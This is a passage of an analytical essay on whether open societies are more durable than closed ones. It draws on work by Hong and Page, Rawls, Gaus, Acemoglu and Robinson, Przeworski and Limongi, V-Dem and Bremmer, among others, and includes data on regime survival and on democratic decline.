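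Hong and Page had also run a simulation, which doesn't rely on a team of identical copies. It places 2,000 answers in a circle and gives each a random value. Each solver has three step lengths and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with 1,000 random circles. Nine random solvers beat the nine best individuals in 97.6% of the runs, but the average scores were close, at 94.8 and 92.5 out of 100.

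Thompson attributed this to randomness. When she built groups with the greatest possible diversity, as Hong and Page measured it, they did worse than a typical random group. Daniel Kuehn defends the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calling most of her criticisms mistaken or irrelevant to its validity, but he considers her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that diversity explains the result. The disagreement is largely about measurement. Hong and Page's measure compares solvers position by position, so the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different steps as possible, these groups clearly beat the random ones.

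Thompson is right that the theorem proves very little. The simulation does show a real effect, but it is unclear how widely it holds. On a random circle, a solver that does well on one problem is no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring answers more alike, which lets skill carry over from one problem to another, as an expert's does. Once neighbouring answers were similar enough, groups of top performers beat diverse groups, again by a small margin. When the researchers also allowed a wider range of step lengths, the diverse groups won again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models are not a reliable guide to when it does.

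In Geller and Misiurewicz's model, from *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, each problem can be solved with some of 20 skills, and harder problems with fewer of them. In one example, two partners have the same two skills, and each partner has a 50% chance of success with each skill that applies. Two weaker partners have four different skills between them, each with a 40% chance. If every skill applies, the stronger pair succeeds about 94% of the time and the diverse pair 87%. If only one of the 20 skills applies, the diverse pair does slightly better, at 8% against 7.5%. In this example, diversity matters more on hard problems, the kind that Deutsch thinks destroy static societies.

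Applying any of this to politics requires further argument, because these models assume that nobody ever mistakes a worse answer for a better one, and real groups do make that mistake. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a study of AI and human groups, found that mixing different AI models raised a group's average gain but made it more likely to lose the best answer that a member had started with. Hong and Page's solvers also all want the same thing, whereas citizens of an open society often disagree about what counts as an improvement. A dictator could also hire a diverse team of engineers without letting anyone criticise the dictatorship.

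### Criticism also creates problems

Free criticism may make a society better at solving problems without making it safer, because a creative society also produces new problems. Around 1930, American chemists developed CFCs as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases used in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Deutsch and Popper had this sort of correction in mind, but it took more than half a century and worked because the damage was slow. A new weapon or pathogen might cause harm too fast for that. Closed regimes can also copy inventions that they would never have made themselves, so an open society may arm its enemies.

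Free discussion helps political movements in the same way, including those that want to end it. The Nazi Party rose from 2.6% of the vote in the German election of May 1928 to 37% in July 1932, using the newspapers, rallies and elections that the Weimar Republic allowed. Criticism can also weaken the traditions that Popper relied on to restrain people in power. Deutsch would answer, correctly, that suppressing new ideas leaves a society helpless against problems it didn't create, but problems of its own making can also destroy it.

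Which danger is greater depends on how fast new problems appear and how well people solve them. Suppose a static society meets one potentially fatal problem per century and has a one in five chance of failing to solve it. Its risk of collapse is about 0.2% a year. A dynamic society that fails to solve only one in fifty such problems, but faces ten of them per century, runs almost the same risk. If it faces twenty, it is more likely to collapse than the static society, even though it is ten times less likely to fail at any given problem.

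## Can people who disagree about values sustain a common order?

Citizens of an open society disagree about religion, morality and the purpose of government. If such disagreements tend to break societies up, an open society won't last, however good it is at solving problems.

### When does a truce become a consensus?

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to show in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how people with deeply different beliefs could sustain a just society for generations. He thought that honest and intelligent people who are free to think and worship will keep disagreeing about how to live, because they weigh complicated evidence differently and have different experiences of life. In his article *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he had argued that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society to one creed.

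John Rawls argued that keeping a society united in its beliefs requires oppression, but his claim doesn't cover how long a government can keep that oppression up. Medieval Europe kept a largely shared Catholic faith for centuries, though Rawls thought this required the Inquisition. He also accepted Immanuel Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or prey to constant civil wars, but he didn't argue that such an autocracy would have to fall.

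Rivals who can't defeat each other may agree to a truce, which Rawls called a *modus vivendi*. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win. In an *overlapping consensus*, each group supports everyone's basic rights for moral reasons of its own. One citizen may believe that God wants faith to be free, another may value individuality as John Stuart Mill did, and a third may think the arrangement is fair.

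Rawls distinguishes a consensus from a truce by asking whether a group would still respect everyone's rights if it became dominant. Only an order that passes this test is stable "for the right reasons", as he later put it. A truce is less likely to last, because birth rates, migration and conversions shift the balance between groups. In 1943, Lebanon's Christian and Muslim leaders divided political offices roughly in line with a 1932 census. The Muslim share of the population then grew while the division of offices stayed much the same, and this was one of the causes of the civil war that began in 1975.

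Rawls also described how a truce might turn into a consensus:

1. Exhausted by conflict, rival groups reluctantly accept equal rights.
2. The constitution puts those rights beyond ordinary politics, so losing a vote no longer threatens anyone's religion.
3. People see others keeping to the terms and begin to trust them.
4. Most people's beliefs are loose enough for them to value the arrangement before they notice any conflict with their creed. When they do notice, they often revise the creed.

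He suggested that people find it hard to believe in the damnation of those they have long cooperated with on fair terms. The Catholic Church condemned religious freedom in the nineteenth century but endorsed it in 1965.

Rawls called his account of this process a conjecture, and the process can stall. The countries of eastern Europe set up independent courts, free media and protections for minorities while applying to join the European Union. According to Ignatieff, in *Rethinking Open Society*, the EU lost much of its leverage once they joined, and some of their rulers began to dismantle these institutions. Ignatieff had a stake in the matter, since he headed a university that Hungary's government was attacking. If he is right, these rulers had accepted only a truce, and they kept it only as long as outsiders rewarded them.

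### How far can diversity support shared rules?

Gerald Gaus, another American philosopher, came to think that Rawls expected too much agreement on principles of justice. *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), which Gaus finished shortly before his death, examines three of Hayek's worries: that the open society goes against human nature, that nobody can justify its rules to everyone who lives under them, and that nobody can control it.

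Hayek worried that an instinct for equality, which people had evolved in small bands with common goals, would turn them against an impersonal market order. Gaus replied that hunter-gatherers resented being bossed around more than they resented differences in wealth. The Niskanen Center's *Can open societies survive?* explains that he thought a society with equal rules for everyone could satisfy this dislike of domination. But he didn't think human nature guaranteed openness, since people also have instincts to dominate and to submit.

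Gaus argued that people can converge on shared moral rules without agreeing about morality. They differ in which rule they prefer and in how much they care that others follow the same one. Those who care most about cooperation switch to the more popular rule first, which makes it more attractive to everyone else.

A simpler example than Gaus's own model shows how this can work. Suppose ten neighbours disagree about when loud music must stop. Six keep to ten o'clock and four prefer midnight, but each of the four will switch to the earlier time once enough people keep to it. If all four are waiting for seven people, nobody switches. If they are waiting for six, seven, eight and nine people respectively, one switches at once, which persuades the next, and soon all ten keep the same rule. The four require more people on average in the second case than in the first, yet they reach agreement because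 they are waiting for different numbers. But if they were waiting for seven, eight, nine and ten, nobody would switch.

Diversity can therefore help people agree, but it doesn't always. Gaus presented his model only as a "proof of concept". In a review of the book, Nick Cowen suggests that great cultural distance may even reduce conflict. Many Americans mocked Mike Pence, the former vice-president, for refusing to dine alone with female colleagues, but they seldom challenge stricter separation of the sexes among Orthodox Jews or observant Muslims. This is only an anecdote, and tolerance of a small minority may not extend to a group large enough to change the law. Cowen also doubts that Gaus convincingly justified the open society's rules, though he thinks Gaus showed how it could stay stable despite deep disagreement.

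Gaus thought central steering fails mainly when a government pursues a specific goal. Many citizens won't share the goal, and people respond to policies in unforeseen ways. Even the effects of car safety rules are hard to establish, and laws that conflict with existing norms often go unenforced. Governments do better when people already want to cooperate but fear that others will cheat, as when fishermen all want to protect a fishery. The state can reassure them by punishing cheats. Gaus wanted most solutions to come from local experiments, with the centre helping successful ones to spread.

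None of this shows that central control must collapse. A ruler who only wants to stay in power needs much less knowledge than one who wants to make the country prosperous. Gaus rejected Hayek's idea that competition between groups weeds out societies with bad rules. He argued that modern states rarely face deadly rivals or chronic scarcity, so badly ordered societies can persist. This is hard to reconcile with the end of his book, where he wrote that the forces behind the open society "cannot long be contained". Cowen notes that Gaus said comparatively little about non-democratic regimes that appear stable.

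### The vote as a credible promise

The Niskanen Center's *Liberal morality needs liberal mythology* argues against Gaus that justifying a political order in theory doesn't win it support in practice. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson looked instead at what people stood to gain. They asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them, and concluded that the elites feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of future redistribution.

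Suppose the poor are well organised in one year out of five and can revolt successfully only then. In such a year the elite can offer them an extra 30.

| Outcome for the poor | Average yearly income |
|---|---|
| The elite rules and pays nothing extra | 20 |
| The elite pays an extra 30, but only when revolt threatens | 26 |
| The poor revolt and take over what survives | 40 |
| The poor vote and tax the rich | 50 |

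While there is a threat of revolt, the elite's offer raises the income of the poor to 50, as much as they would get under democracy. But the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so they expect an average of 20 + (1/5 × 30) = 26 a year. Revolt would bring them 40 a year, so they revolt while they can. The elite would gladly promise to keep paying, but nothing would force it to pay in a quiet year. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves. They can expect 50 a year and have no reason to revolt, while the elite keeps more than it would after a revolution.

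The figure of 26 gives every year equal weight. If the poor value each year 10% less than the one before, the offer is worth about 28 a year to them, because the first payment comes immediately, but they still do better by revolting.

But if revolt threatened in more than two years out of three, the payments would average over 40 and the elite could keep power. A strong opposition can therefore make democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state but kept real power from parliament until the end of the First World War. They also suggested that land reform helped South Korea and Taiwan postpone democracy for decades. The theory explains how some closed regimes last as well as why others open up.

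British history partly supports Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Earl Grey, introducing reform to Parliament in 1831, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", and the 1867 reform followed riots in Hyde Park. But Grey's reform, the 1832 Act, raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without the vote. In the simple model, extending the vote works as a promise to the poor only if it makes them a majority of voters, so explaining the 1832 Act requires adding a middle class to the model. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party rivalry and middle-class pressure also played a part, especially in votes for women.

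The model also assumes that democracy brings redistribution and that nobody can take the vote away again. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) reported that researchers were far from agreeing on how democracy affects inequality. Coups sometimes take the vote away, so a full explanation has to show why democracy lasts after the threat of revolution has faded. The poor also need some power to threaten the elite, and AGI might weaken that power.

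### Why do election losers accept defeat?

The political scientist Adam Przeworski thinks that election losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. To show that this expectation could be enough to keep the peace, he imagined choosing governments by tossing a coin in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. Politicians would then have no electoral reason to behave well, but the parties might still remain peaceful.

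Suppose two parties share 100 each term, with 70 going to the winner of a fair toss and 30 to the loser. If the loser rebels, it can expect only 45 a term, because fighting destroys some of what they would share. Over ten terms, rebellion brings 450. Accepting defeat brings 30 now and an average of 50 in each of the next nine terms, or 480, so the loser waits. But if the loser has only a one in four chance of winning each later toss, its total falls to 390 and it does better by fighting. Elections are therefore riskier where parties follow ethnic or religious lines and the same group always loses.

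The winner makes a similar calculation, since cancelling the next toss would give the loser a reason to fight. Elections need no outside enforcer when each side prefers to keep to the rules as long as the other does.

Przeworski argues that the parties take turns in power through elections, rather than dividing the spoils according to their strength, because no agreement can cover everything that might happen. Whoever held power permanently would use the gaps in the agreement to weaken the others. Voting is also better than tossing a coin, because it shows each side how many people might resist it. Przeworski thinks votes become a poorer guide to resistance when fighting depends more on training and technology than on numbers.

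Accepting defeat is hardest the first time, when nobody knows what the winners will do. A Polish communist reformer told Przeworski that what mattered was not whether his party would lose an election but "what we would lose". *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) describes Przeworski's study of about 3,000 elections since 1788. On average, countries held nine elections before one first changed the government. The second change took only 3.4 more elections and the third 2.3. Elections never broke down in a country after more than six such changes in a row, or more than nine if France's collapse in 1940 counts.

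Practice may not be the whole explanation, because countries that have changed governments many times also tend to be richer, and Przeworski found that income mattered most to democracy's survival. Elected leaders can also undermine their opponents without abolishing elections. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, he points to Poland and Brazil as evidence that voters can reverse this.

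Rawls would call Przeworski's arrangement a truce. Przeworski is sceptical of consensus and thinks serious conflicts remain however much people agree on. His evidence suggests that a truce can last a long time if each side expects another turn in government. Rawls's worry becomes pressing when one side expects never to win again, or is strong enough to stop holding elections safely. At that point, only a moral commitment to other people's rights would restrain it. Repeated peaceful changes of government might help create that commitment by giving opponents reasons to trust one another.

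### Does freedom use up what it depends on?

The German constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde wrote in the 1960s that the liberal, secular state depends on conditions it cannot guarantee. It needs citizens with moral convictions and some sense of belonging together, but it can't force these on people without ceasing to be liberal. Böckenförde supported the liberal state and thought it had to take this risk for the sake of freedom.

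Rawls partly agreed. He compared tolerance and willingness to compromise to capital, which people build up slowly and must keep renewing. But he thought that fair institutions tend to encourage these virtues, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 2004 that citizens can develop solidarity by taking part in democratic politics. Neither argument shows that open societies can guarantee their own foundations, but closed states can't guarantee theirs either, since a dictator depends on the loyalty of his officials and guards. Böckenförde's point is a good reason to doubt that open societies are permanently stable, but it isn't a reason to think closed ones are more stable.

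In *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018), the American political theorist Patrick Deneen argued that liberalism failed because it succeeded in freeing individuals from family, church and local community, which liberal societies had inherited and relied on. Isolated people then depend more on the market and the state, and they lose the habit of governing themselves. Rawls answered this sort of complaint by saying that a liberal state refuses only to impose one community on everybody, and that people can still find community in churches and other associations. Deneen can reply that the freedom to join a church means little if law and commerce keep weakening churches. But industrialisation and the growth of cities broke up old communities under communist governments too, so it is hard to know how much of the loss to blame on liberalism. Deneen's remedy in the book was to build strong local communities,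 which people can do more safely in an open society than in a closed one.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who influenced Böckenförde and joined the Nazi Party in 1933, rejected pluralism. He held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that democracy requires a homogeneous people and, if necessary, the removal of those who don't fit. He also argued that a state which gives every party an equal chance can't defend itself against one that means to abolish elections after winning them. This problem is close to Popper's paradox of tolerance, and a democracy can respond by restricting such parties without making its citizens alike. In Przeworski's account, the losers of an election don't have to be friends with the winners, as long as they expect another chance. If Rawls is right that free people keep coming to different conclusions, keeping a people homogeneous would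 also require constant coercion. Germany's collapse into dictatorship in 1933 shows how weak a young democracy can be. By Przeworski's count, elections there had changed the government only three times.

In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) defends openness but thinks free societies have turned against it. Alexander distinguishes four kinds of openness: free movement between countries, transparency, the free exchange of ideas, and communities that welcome different groups. Many people now see immigration as a danger, some ideas as harmful and other groups as rivals. Transparency, which should expose the powerful, exposes ordinary people's private lives to companies. Alexander blames fear and group loyalty, along with the politicians and social media companies that benefit from stirring them up.

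Alexander's examples come mainly from the United States and Britain, and not all of them show people rejecting openness in Popper's sense. Someone who wants less immigration may still support free speech and fair elections. But his account weakens Rawls's hope that people who have lived with openness will become more attached to it.

Alexander also doubts that Popper's piecemeal reforms can reverse the trend, because the problems are connected and solving one may worsen another. He compares society to a landscape of hills, where someone who takes only small upward steps may get stuck on a low hill, unable to reach a higher one without first going down. He therefore wants governments to plan related reforms together, without redesigning society as a whole. Popper's objection to large plans still has some force, because changing several things at once makes it harder to tell which of them worked.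 But Shearmur reads Popper as saying that what matters is whether people can notice a failure and undo it. If so, a government could introduce the reforms in stages and drop those that fail.

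## How long have open and closed orders lasted?

If open societies find their mistakes sooner and settle conflicts more peacefully, they should also last longer than closed ones. Researchers have compared how long the two kinds survive, but their answers depend on whether they measure how long a leader, a regime or a type of government lasts. A regime may survive the fall of its dictator, and if the regime falls too, another dictatorship may replace it.

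### Rulers, regimes and spells of dictatorship

A shah and then his son ruled Iran from 1925 until the revolution of 1979, when clerics took power. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) count the monarchy and the clerical state as two regimes, because the revolution changed the rules about who could lead and whose interests mattered. Someone asking how long Iran has gone without democracy would instead count one "spell" of autocracy since 1925.

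Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before they were ousted. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median unbroken spell of autocracy, which could include several regimes, lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy, so we can infer little about whether dictatorship itself is unstable from how many dictators fell.

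Some kinds of autocracy last much longer than others. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, against about 2% of monarchies. Military regimes and "personalist" ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, lasted a median of only eight years. Regimes run by a dominant party lasted far longer, about as long as a typical spell. The low failure rate for monarchies overstates their durability, because many weak ones had already fallen by the early post-war decades.

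Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that the most durable modern autocracies began in violent social revolutions. A revolutionary government that attacks powerful interests often provokes a war. If it wins, it emerges with united leaders, an army it built itself and few organised rivals. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years. Geddes and colleagues count 16 countries under communist regimes in 1988. Five of those regimes, including China's, Cuba's and Vietnam's, were still in power in 2014.

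Counting only the revolutionary governments that won their wars would exaggerate how long such regimes last. The Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 lasted little more than four months, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam invaded.

### Closed orders that lasted for centuries

Some closed orders of the past lasted far longer than the Soviet Union. Egypt had kings from about 3100 BCE, some 2,700 years before Alexander the Great conquered it in 332 BCE. Ancient historians divided its rulers into about thirty dynasties, so a typical dynasty lasted less than a century. Central rule broke down several times, occasionally for more than a century, and foreigners sometimes held the throne, but new rulers kept restoring the monarchy. Later rulers could even undo a predecessor's mistake. In the fourteenth century BCE the pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the old gods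 in favour of one of his own, and his successors brought them back, though they could do so only after he died.

The Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. They banned Christianity, forbade their subjects to go abroad and allowed no Europeans except the Dutch to trade. Most of those 265 years were peaceful, but the regime fell 15 years after American warships arrived in 1853. Japan kept its emperors throughout, and the monarchy survived the fall of the shoguns who had ruled in its name.

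China had emperors, with interruptions, from 221 BCE to 1912. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the ecologist Chi Xu says the upper limit for a Chinese dynasty was around 300 years. Imperial rule therefore lasted about seven times as long as the longest dynasty.

If an "order" is a type of rule, Egypt and China are counterexamples to the claim that closed orders cannot last. A defender could say instead that every individual closed regime eventually falls, but this claim, like Deutsch's about static societies, sets no limit on how long that may take.

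Mass democracy is much younger. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Even counting from then, the oldest mass democracy is about half as old as the Tokugawa regime was when it fell. Many scholars date full democracy in the United States only from 1965, when the Voting Rights Act outlawed racial discrimination at the polls.

States seem to grow more fragile as they age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied demographers' methods for studying human deaths to premodern states, estimating the risk that a state of a given age would soon end. This risk rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to survive much longer than the rest.

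Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern in two databases, one of 324 states and the other of 291. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that an empire's risk of ending did not change with age. If Scheffer and colleagues are right and modern democracies age in the same way, none of these democracies has yet reached its most dangerous years.

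The study can't show whether open states outlast closed ones, because hardly any premodern state was open in Popper's sense. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the larger database leaves out city-states, which excludes Athens and many other self-governing cities. It also leaves out Venice and Pisa because their dates or status as states were too uncertain.

The end of a state can also mean different things. Kemp's dates cover complete collapses, coups that put a new dynasty on the throne, and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to 1204, when crusaders took Constantinople, or to 1453, when the Turks did. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, describes a stricter version of the database in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

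### Do democracies outlast dictatorships?

The best-known comparison of modern democracies and dictatorships, *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997), covers 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 and counts 101 democracies and 123 dictatorships. Dictatorship was slightly more durable on these figures. Overall, 2.1% of dictatorships became democracies each year, while 2.4% of democracies became dictatorships.

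But Przeworski and Limongi counted successive dictatorships as one, so even Iran's revolution, which replaced one dictatorship with another, didn't count as a failure. The dictatorships in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted a median of 14 years, which implies about a 5% chance of falling each year if the risk is constant. That is twice the rate for Przeworski and Limongi's democracies, though the two studies cover somewhat different countries and years. Individual dictatorships were therefore more fragile than individual democracies, but a country under dictatorship was about as likely to remain under some form of dictatorship as a democracy was to remain democratic.

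Przeworski and Limongi's most important finding was about income per person, which they measured in 1985 US dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per person | Dictatorships becoming democracies each year | Democracies becoming dictatorships each year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
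| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

In the poorest countries, the expected lifespan of a democracy was about eight years and that of a dictatorship about 150. Above $4,000, democracies were more durable. The weak claim, that open societies are more robust on average, is therefore false for poor countries in this period and true for richer ones. The assumption that open orders never fail is false, since 39 of the 101 democracies did.

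The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person had reached $6,055 in 1975, the year before the army seized power. Above that level, none of the 32 democracies failed in a combined 736 years, including 252 years of economic crisis. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracies are "certain to survive" in wealthy countries.

Their explanation resembles Przeworski's account of why election losers accept defeat. A group that fights for dictatorship hopes to take everything instead of a share. In a rich country even the losers live fairly well, so the group values the extra income less. A war would also destroy more wealth, and the country would take longer to recover. Education also helped democracies survive, but income had a much stronger effect.

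The word "certain" is too strong. With a true risk of about 0.4% a year, there would still be roughly a 1 in 20 chance of no failures in 736 years, yet only about 1 in 55 democracies would survive 1,000 years. The 32 democracies also lived through the same few decades, many of them as allies, so they aren't 32 independent tests.

Przeworski and Limongi also worked out what would happen if these rates never changed. In rich countries, 5.7% of dictatorships became democracies each year, and 0.23% of democracies became dictatorships. At those rates, the share of democracies would settle at 5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 0.23), or about 96%, because at that point as many countries enter democracy as leave it. This result depends on dictatorships continuing to become democracies. If only 0.1% did so each year, the long-run share would drop to about 30%, and if none did, it would drop to zero.

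Some democracies have since failed at incomes above Argentina's. Thailand's coup of 2006 is the best-known example. Elected leaders in Hungary and Türkiye weakened democracy gradually, without a coup. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies both countries as "electoral autocracies" at the end of 2025, meaning that they held elections that were not free and fair. Both countries' incomes were well above the Argentine threshold when they lost their democratic status. Wealth may therefore protect democracies better against military coups than against elected leaders.

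### Wealth, foreign support and survivors

Rich democracies might have lasted because of their wealth rather than their openness. If so, their record is weak evidence that free criticism keeps a society stable, unless openness also made them rich. *Income and Democracy* (2009) notes that democracy might cause growth, or that some other factor might determine both. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* checks for such a factor by controlling for lasting historical differences between countries. With these controls, higher income neither brings down dictatorships nor keeps democracies from falling. Whatever put some countries on a path to wealth centuries ago may also have helped their democracies last.

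The sample of rich dictatorships is also very small. For countries with incomes above $7,000, Przeworski and Limongi had 619 years of democracy but only 30 years of dictatorship, during which one dictatorship fell. They left out six countries that earned at least half their income from oil. Rich monarchies on the Persian Gulf have since remained both wealthy and closed for decades. Nine democracies fell in countries with incomes above $3,000, and four of those failures were in Argentina, so a theory based on the nine would largely be about one country.

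Foreign powers affect both kinds of regime. The United States and the Soviet Union supported friendly dictatorships during the Cold War, and Geddes and colleagues show that the number of dominant-party regimes fell by about half when it ended. The United States also gave many of the rich democracies military protection over the same period. West Germany and Japan became democracies under foreign occupation. It is hard to tell how long any of these regimes would have lasted without help.

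Survivorship bias also distorts the comparison. People remember the Tokugawa shoguns because they lasted, and forget the many warlords who didn't. A list of today's oldest democracies leaves out Germany's Weimar Republic. Studies that follow every regime from its beginning avoid this mistake, but Przeworski and Limongi began their analysis with 1950, after the democratic collapses of the 1920s and 1930s. They estimated that incomes in Austria, Finland, Germany and Italy were all below $2,000 when democracy fell. These failures fit their theory, though they called the estimates "rather heroic".

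### How much has democracy declined?

V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, has recorded a long decline. In its 2026 report, Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, though the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because many countries are close to the dividing line. The number of liberal democracies, which combine free elections with courts and legislatures that restrain the government, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18.

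The size of the decline depends on whether the average weights countries by population. If every country counts equally, democracy in 2025 was back at its 1995 level, about 10% below its peak. If countries count by population, it was back at its 1978 level and 30% below its peak. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that drop. The total therefore depends heavily on whether experts place India just above or just below the threshold for democracy.

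Nord and colleagues consider the decline of democracy in the United States the fastest in modern history. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, the country fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. It lost its status as a liberal democracy, mainly because the president had taken over powers that belong to Congress. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. V-Dem still classed the country as a democracy, partly because it rescores elections only in election years and had judged those of 2024 free and fair. No country in V-Dem's region of Western Europe and North America had become an autocracy.

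Countries can also recover. Of the 18 countries where democracy was improving, ten were reversing a recent decline. Autocracies that begin to democratise succeed about 70% of the time. But 20 of the 44 declining countries were losing recent gains. Many regime changes in both directions therefore don't last.

Some political scientists doubt that the worldwide decline is as large as V-Dem's figures suggest. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that don't require expert judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of heavy news coverage of backsliding.

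Researchers associated with V-Dem, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied that simple counts miss the subtler methods of modern autocrats and that tests showed no sign that experts had become harsher. An elected leader can keep holding elections while filling the courts with allies and frightening newspaper owners, and a count of election results will show this late, if at all. Little and Meng's evidence is still a good reason not to rely on small changes in the world average. It casts less doubt on cases such as Venezuela, where the facts are much clearer.

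Counts from different V-Dem reports also aren't comparable, because V-Dem recalculates all its scores every year, including those for past years. Democracy Without Borders gives the 2025 report's count as 29 liberal democracies, and the 2026 report has 31, even though the United States was no longer classed as one. This increase doesn't mean that liberal democracy had started to recover.

### The J-curve

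Both very closed and very open states may be more stable than those in between, as the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The J Curve* (2006). In his graph of stability against openness, a tightly closed state starts out fairly stable. As it opens up, its stability falls, then rises until it is a mature democracy, more stable than it was when closed. A ruler who starts to open a closed country therefore makes it less stable at first, and may be tempted to close it again.

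If Bremmer is right, the strong claim is wrong, because closed states can be stable too. But his curve supports one part of the claim, that mixed forms don't last. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, also finds that regimes combining democratic and autocratic features are prone to unrest as problems build up.

Yet mixed forms are very common. In V-Dem's figures for 2025, 113 of 179 countries were electoral autocracies or electoral democracies. Electoral democracies hold fair elections but have weaker checks on the government than liberal democracies. Individual countries may pass through this middle ground quickly while others take their place, but the claim that mixed forms never last long is false. One party governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000 while holding regular elections. In Venice, a closed circle of noble families elected the head of state from 1297 until Napoleon's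 conquest in 1797.

Bremmer now thinks AI could reverse the J curve. In a 2025 column in the Nepali Times, he argued that the early internet favoured open societies because it spread information and helped citizens organise. Large datasets and digital surveillance have since shifted power to the governments and companies that control them. He expects AI to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile at first, which would flatten the J into a shallow U. Later, if a few governments and companies control the best models, closed states could become the most stable.

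Bremmer thinks this outcome can be avoided only if decentralised open-source AI prevails. He gives the example of Taiwanese engineers who are building a public model on one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He accepts that open models could also help people who want to do harm.

Bremmer's forecast is a hypothesis, since he doesn't measure how far AI has moved any country along the curve or changed the curve's shape. He cites the reversal of the Arab Spring and the weakening of the press and courts in Hungary and Türkiye, but most of this happened before AI systems became powerful. Nord and colleagues blame democratic decline in the United States on a president who expanded his powers and a Congress that let him, both of which could have happened without AI. But Bremmer is right that the balance between open and closed states may change with technology. Przeworski and Limongi measured risks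 in a period when no ruler could use AI to stay in power.

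## What has brought closed regimes to an end?

Whether new technology could keep closed regimes in power depends on what has removed them so far. The economist Bryan Caplan studied the most extreme closed regimes, totalitarian ones, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian governments try to transform how people think and behave, while merely authoritarian ones let obedient subjects live fairly normal lives. Caplan thought most of the evidence suggested that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by accident rather than by nature, though he admitted that there were very few cases and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counted as only one.

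### Defeat in war and loss of faith

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Caplan argues that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and could have ruled for life had he followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals favoured. Caplan plays down the officers who nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes changed under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the forced labourers. He also made it the official party line that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised believers. The colleagues who removed him in 1964 silenced discussion of the party's "mistakes" but didn't bring back mass killing. As the leadership aged, it became hard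 to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. Three general secretaries died in less than three years, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms led to larger and larger changes. The communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

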